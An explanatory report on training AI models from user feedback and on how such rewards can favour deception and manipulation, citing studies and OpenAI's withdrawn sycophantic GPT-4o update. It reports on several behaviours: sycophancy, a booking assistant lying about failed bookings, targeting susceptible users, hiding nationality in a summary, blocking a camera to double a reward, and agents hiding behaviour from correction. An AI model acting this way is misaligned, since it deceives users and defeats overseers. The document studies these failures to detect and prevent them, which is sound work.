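Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that hour, a user may keep an edit and be pleased with it even though it contains a security hole that someone finds months later. An edit may also stay in the code because nobody read it. The reward doesn't account for the effect on the colleague who will have to maintain the code.

Frequent releases make it harder to learn from defects that appear late. If a new version is released every five hours, a defect found after six months comes from a model about 880 versions behind the current one. A developer could still learn from it by recording which version wrote each line and checking later which lines people had to repair. A long-running comparison group, as recommended earlier for surrogates, would also help. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on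 longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Clearer feedback should help with faults that are visible when the work is finished, but not with those that take months to appear.

### Learning from follow-up messages

Rejecting a suggestion shows that something was wrong with it, but not what. Users often explain the problem in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses that message to compute a separate advantage for each token, without ratings or a reward model.

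The method has the model reread its own reply twice, once as it originally stood and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. Each token then gets

advantage = log (probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it 0.1 when the complaint is added to the prompt. The comma's advantage is ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its advantage is +0.18. The update therefore makes "YES" more likely and the comma that begins the unwanted words less likely. When the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

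The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 conversations from WildChat. They used one set that earlier researchers had selected for its feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes, and another drawn at random.

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
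| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data were noisy, and they were also off-policy because they came from users' old conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training a smaller Qwen model to imitate the replies in those conversations cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while the new method raised it to 46.1. The benefit therefore came from the users' reactions, not the replies.

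The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. Real people are less consistent than simulated users, and the researchers haven't yet tested the method in a live service.

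A follow-up message, like a rating at the end of a conversation, doesn't show how things turned out, and a user who leaves without replying provides no data. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish helpful feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Learning from corrections

Sometimes the user supplies the right answer. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a code-completion model at the Chinese technology company Tencent on the code that programmers ended up with. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the text just before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between these two points until the programmer moves to another file or changes the text on either side. Another language model trims the result to the part that was needed at the time of the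 suggestion, and further checks remove errors and passwords.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% with the original model and 37.6% with the new one. The five-month figures compare different months instead of randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. This could happen if the new model made fewer or shorter suggestions.

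The researchers also had to limit the number of examples in which the right answer was to write nothing, because an excess of them made the model stay silent too often, much as Composer had drifted towards asking questions.

The quality of a correction depends on the person who made it, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick hack. They currently follow edits for minutes or hours. For work that lasts weeks, they expect it to be hard to tell which suggestion led to which part of the result. This is another case of the credit-assignment problem.

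### Community Notes

Each of these rewards comes from one user's reaction to a reply meant for that user. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, instead has a social objective. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

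#### How the scoring works

The algorithm codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates these values from the ratings alone, and in practice fᵤ closely follows the rater's political leaning.

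In the invented example below, μ + iᵤ is 0.5 for every rater, and fᵤ is 1 for raters on one side and −1 for those on the other.

| Note | Average from 90 raters on one side | Average from 10 on the other | Overall average | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Note A would win even though Note B has the higher average, because Note B's viewpoint explains all of its support. The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so a note with few ratings rarely scores high enough to appear.

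What opponents agree on is often true, but not always. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The helpfulness score also doesn't measure how quickly a note appears. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, so even an excellent note can reach people too late.

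#### Training on agreement

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training models on this score, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would judge a draft note. The system would calculate the expected helpfulness score from these predictions and use it as the reward. Volunteers would still decide which notes X shows.

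The researchers warn that a model might learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate, and that better models could find plausible evidence for almost any claim. A model might also settle on one bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding some variety as well. They add that too many notes could exhaust the raters.

X has since put part of this idea into practice. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, describe a note-writing system that uses a version of X's Grok model trained on data about which notes people found helpful. They don't specify the training algorithm. The system predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, drafts several notes, and rejects those that raters would probably dislike. Once a note has three ratings, another model checks it every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail.

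In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time.

#### How AI-written notes did

Three independent studies compared how often notes by AI writers and by people became visible to everyone.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all AI writers over seven months. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) compared the other kinds of notes with a newer kind, which an AI model drafts and then revises after suggestions from volunteers.

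| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The studies disagree partly because they compare different posts. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged and can choose the most promising, while people write about anything, including spam. This favours the AI writers in the two larger comparisons. In Li and Bakker's trial, AI and human notes were about the same posts, but the AI writer had to wait for users to flag them. When a post received both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the scoring holds back notes with few ratings.

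Individual ratings avoid much of this problem. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Among people who rated every note on a post, the average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. This is good evidence that AI models can write notes that people with different views find helpful, but it doesn't show that the notes are more accurate.

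The AI writers' main weakness was writing unnecessary notes. In the R Street Institute data, raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some AI notes corrected jokes as if they were serious claims. A reward like Tab's, which scores making no suggestion above making an unwanted one, addresses this problem directly.

The notes that volunteers helped to revise did worst. Only 1.8% were shown to everyone, even though the revisions improved their scores. They had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each revision counts as a new note that needs its own ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Any live system faces this trade-off between releasing new versions quickly and getting more feedback on each one.

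Testing drafts on real people can also do harm before the ratings are collected. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and a US senator repeated the claim.

Errors could also spread because so few systems write so many of the notes. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If one of them learns to make a persuasive mistake, it may appear in thousands of notes, and the helpfulness score won't show it because the raters believed it. To find such mistakes, X would need professional fact-checkers to check a random sample of visible notes, and would have to keep their verdicts out of the reward.

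## Detecting and preventing rewards that favour deception and manipulation

A model can raise any reward that depends on a person's reaction by changing what the person believes or wants, which is often easier than making them better off. For example, a fact-checking note that convinces its raters earns a good score even if it is false.

### Influence as a route to reward

Suppose the developer rewards the health coach whenever a user answers yes to "Did you go for a walk today?" The coach could get more yeses by helping her find a free half-hour, by telling her that a trip to the kitchen counts, or by making her ashamed to say no. Only the first would improve her health, and it is also the hardest, because it depends on her meetings, the weather and her knee, while the other two depend only on how she reacts to a message.

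A policy gradient distinguishes between these routes only by how much reward they earn. Say 40% of users normally answer yes, advice about scheduling raises this to 44%, and the kitchen message raises it to 60%. Against a baseline of 40%, the average advantages are 0.04 and 0.20, so training reinforces the kitchen message five times as strongly. The model also learns about that message sooner, because by the earlier rule for learning one choice, detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 25 outcomes, while detecting an effect of 0.04 takes about 625. Training can therefore teach the model to deceive without anyone intending it, as long as the model occasionally writes such a message.

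An AI coach designed to get people to exercise can't avoid influencing them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. A rough test is whether a message would still work if the user knew why the coach had sent it. Truthfully telling a user that walking lowers blood pressure passes, but shaming her into agreeing probably doesn't.

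### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. The title is their name for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty or safety.

El and Zou used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1. Each model read descriptions of 1,024 electronics products and wrote competing sales pitches for each product. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and each chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, which has the same effect as a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. In another version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.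 The models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o checked their messages about new products, candidates and articles for false or harmful content.

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and vote figures don't measure real purchases or votes. The 6.3% increase in sales means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would be a tie. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the rise in dishonesty from another. In the table, both numbers come from the same run, for the models that also learned from comments.

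| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | False messages before | False messages after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 26.2% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |

In 1,024 messages, the rise for sales is about three extra deceptive pitches, which is weak evidence, and the rise for social media is about 32 extra false posts. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, and one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm got worse. In the exception, the share of Llama's posts that were false fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts won more comparisons.

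Because the audience was simulated, these percentages don't predict what would happen in a real market. The simulated customers saw only the pitches and never received the product, so they couldn't catch an invented material, and the model faced no penalty for lying. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know better and punish false claims. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more often, and deceptive marketing still rose, by 18.0% on average. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and the average rise in social media disinformation fell from 71.1% to 9.2%.

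Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. The researchers didn't test whether false claims caused this preference, or whether buyers would have regretted the purchase. The experiment is good evidence that selecting messages for approval can make false ones more common without anyone asking for them, but much weaker evidence of the size of the increase.

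### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. It updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model's behaviour was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

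The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

A useful signal can make training favour flattery if its weight is too high. Suppose flattery lowers a reply's score on the main signal by 1 point and raises its user rating by 2 points. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2, and training starts to favour it, even though the ratings may be just as informative as before about everything else.

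OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company doesn't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise, so it could miss sycophancy for the same reason the reward did.

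OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate rating, but a user can stay satisfied with advice that harmed her if she never learns of the harm.

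### Singling out susceptible users

Researchers had published a warning about training on user ratings five months before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. They trained it in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

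- A booking assistant whose booking tool had failed told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error.
- A therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence or theft in users who already wanted to do these things.
- An advice chatbot left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- A chatbot answering political questions agreed strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

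The researchers then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background, and it encouraged them while behaving properly with the rest.

Even if only 2% of users are susceptible to a harmful reply, training can favour sending it to them, because it can make the reply more likely for one kind of user and less likely for another. Suppose the reply raises the reward by 0.5 with a susceptible user and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. Sending it to everyone changes the average reward by −0.48, while sending it only to the susceptible 2% changes it by +0.01. The ratings from the other 98% therefore don't discourage the model from sending the reply to susceptible users.

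Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped more, but it sometimes led to subtler harmful behaviour. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in the models, and they detected nothing when only 2% of users were susceptible. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't help much either, because it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

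A language model played the users, and the researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward. The researchers also describe the advice scenario's setup as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what behaviour training can produce if such users exist, but not how many exist.

Later work with real people supports parts of the warning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant and flagged those that could disempower users by undermining their judgement. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is only a correlation, but it means training on ratings could make such conversations more common.

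*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* summarises an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Because the objective came from the researchers rather than from training, the experiment helps show whether users notice manipulation, but not how it arises. The paper also cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well the manipulation worked. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts therefore can't replace measuring what people do afterwards.

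These studies show that users' ratings can reward harmful influence and fail to reveal it. Those are two of the conditions for a model to learn to single out susceptible users, but none of the studies observed this in a deployed model.

### Rewards taken from the environment

One proposed remedy is to rely less on people's opinions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose training AI agents mainly on "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences instead of someone's prediction of them. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be an exam result. They argue that an agent trained on experts' judgements can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue.

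A single measurement rarely captures what a user wants, so they suggest that a neural network should choose and combine the measurements. In a simple version,

reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent learns to maximise this reward, while the system adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ according to the user's satisfaction. If the user says she is exhausted, the system might reduce the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measurements from the environment as the lower-level one. They argue that it would let people correct a bad reward gradually, as they do with goals they set for each other. They concede that it gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

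A grounded reward would remove the incentive for the kitchen message, because a trip to the kitchen doesn't add 3,000 steps, however the coach words it. But the coach could still influence the user in harmful ways. If messages that make her feel guilty add 1,000 steps a day and kind ones add 600, with the same sleep and heart rate, any positive weight on steps favours the guilt-inducing messages. The top-level goal, her satisfaction, also has the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings, because flattery can raise it.

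Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have objected that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if a powerful agent would do something terrible whichever combination of the measurements it maximised. They also doubt that people will always be able to correct mistakes as they appear, because an agent that plans well enough may foresee the correction and hide its behaviour until nobody can stop it. They accept that finding and fixing bad rewards works today and expect it to keep working for a while.

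Cursor corrected its coding agent's reward hacks this way, and the method suits a health coach whose failures are visible and reversible. The objection about hidden behaviour concerns agents much more capable than the coach, but the objection about measurements applies now, because the system can't weight guilt or dread unless someone records it.

### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose keeping people's own judgements in the reward but asking for them later. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If the coach disagreed with her, it would have to give its reasons, and she could overrule it.

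Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeated for weeks it can keep her from facing the truth, and no rating of a single reply would penalise it. They suggest three kinds of training signal:

| Signal | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of each reply | Does it sympathise without endorsing her interpretation? | Researchers must show that these features lead to better lives |
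| A value model | A prediction, partway through a conversation, of how it will turn out | Someone must first define a good outcome |
| Comparison of whole conversations | Which one led to less regret weeks later? | Companies must follow users over time |

They also want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation, unjustified agreement and encouragement to escalate a conflict, so that a high score on other measures can't make up for these behaviours.

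The proposal rests partly on research suggesting that people readily follow personal advice from AI models but that their well-being doesn't improve, and that sycophantic models make users more dependent and less inclined to help others. But Anderson and colleagues haven't trained such a model, so it isn't clear that the proposal would work. The signal may be very weak. If a year of better conversations raised life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, a trial would need about 6,400 people per group to detect it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this.

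Delayed ratings are harder to manipulate than immediate ones because the user has had time to see what happened. But a model that talks to the user every day can reduce their regret either by giving better advice or by convincing them that bad advice worked out well. Companies would need to compare what users report with measurements that the model can't change by persuading the user, such as readings taken at a clinic.

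### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for the opposite approach. They are concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. For example, an AI coach might ask a user in the first week what she is ashamed of, then use her answer in the sixth week to get her to walk. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce asking the question because it contributed to the later reward.

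MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the two methods train the model to maximise different quantities:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, which may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the future without seeing its results. MONA amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 and adding the overseer's approval to the reward. The only reward for the question about shame is then the overseer's approval in the first week. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

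The researchers tested MONA in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step.

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning did | What MONA did |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them | Scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
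| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera, then pushed in both blocks for a double reward | Pushed in one block |

The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small simulated grid. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, MONA's performance didn't change, but the ordinary agent's fell sharply, which showed that the ordinary agent was using nationality.

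The ordinary agent hid the nationality when a monitor penalised mentions of it, and hid it in the same way when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor caused them.

#### What MONA gives up

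MONA earned less measured reward in all three tasks. In the loan task, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and in the grid it collected one reward instead of two. These losses are harmless because the extra reward came from cheating. MONA loses something valuable when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Training the health coach with MONA would give up the chance of finding a message that no expert would have thought of, which is one of the main attractions of training on outcomes. Some critics of Silver and Sutton's proposal consider MONA too limiting for this reason.

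The overseer's judgement doesn't have to be perfect, though MONA worked better in the grid when the approval was more accurate. When the approval was noisy, letting the agent look a few steps ahead could restore good performance without cheating, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

The agent also cheated again when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and its result was used as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy towards the right decision for that nationality. Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used for their shopping chatbot, which also depends on results, even if they are simulated.

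The two methods mostly address different failures. Hindsight feedback can penalise a single bad action, such as a false claim about a television. MONA can't penalise such an action, and it wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, because one flattering reply is enough to earn a good rating. It helps against plans that need several steps, which matter more as agents take on longer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first, but they do recommend considering it early for uses that can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

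A developer of a coach could borrow part of the idea by having the overseer approve messages based on evidence from past trials, such as the finding that concrete plans help people exercise. But if the developer keeps retraining the overseer on the results of the coach's own messages, the approval will come to depend on outcomes and gradually stop providing protection.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign that a reward favours deception or manipulation is that it keeps rising while other evidence gets worse. Liang and colleagues saw this in simulation, where user satisfaction rose as utility fell. Developers can watch for several forms of this pattern.

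| Warning sign | In the coaching example | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises along with complaints or cancellations | More users report walks, but more also delete the app | The coach is putting pressure on people |
| Ratings fall sharply when users answer again later | A plan gets five stars on Sunday and two a month later | The coach is promising too much |
| An independent measure doesn't follow the reward | Reported walks rise, but phones record no more steps | The coach has changed the answers, not the behaviour |
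| A few users account for most of the gain | Nearly all the extra reward comes from lonely users | The coach has found people it can exploit |
| Replies change with irrelevant personal details | The same question gets riskier advice when the user seems trusting | The coach is choosing whom to mislead |
| Experts are uneasy although the numbers look good | A physiotherapist dislikes the tone but can't say why | The tests have the same blind spot as the reward |

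Averages can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a new version raises the share of them who regret following its advice from 10% to 50%. Overall regret rises only from 10% to 10.8%, and a trial would need about 23,000 people per arm to detect the change. Among susceptible users alone, about 21 per arm would be enough, and roughly 1,050 users would include that many on average. The developer therefore has to decide before the trial which groups to examine, such as people who are lonely, in debt or unusually dependent on the coach.

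A developer can check whether replies depend on personal details without waiting for outcomes. The developer can send the model pairs of requests that differ in one detail about the user, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality, and have people compare the replies. The requests should come from the conversations used in training, because Williams and colleagues' models looked normal on standard tests. It also helps to compare the model's claims with records it can't change, such as those showing whether a booking went through.

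At least some of these measures have to stay out of the reward. If the developer penalises the coach for complaints, it may learn to talk users out of complaining, and the number of complaints will no longer show whether anything is wrong.

Before release, the developer should decide how large a decline in these measures will stop training, and keep the previous version ready to restore. Restoring it doesn't undo what people have already done on the new version's advice, but the developer can at least use the saved version numbers to contact users who may have been harmed.
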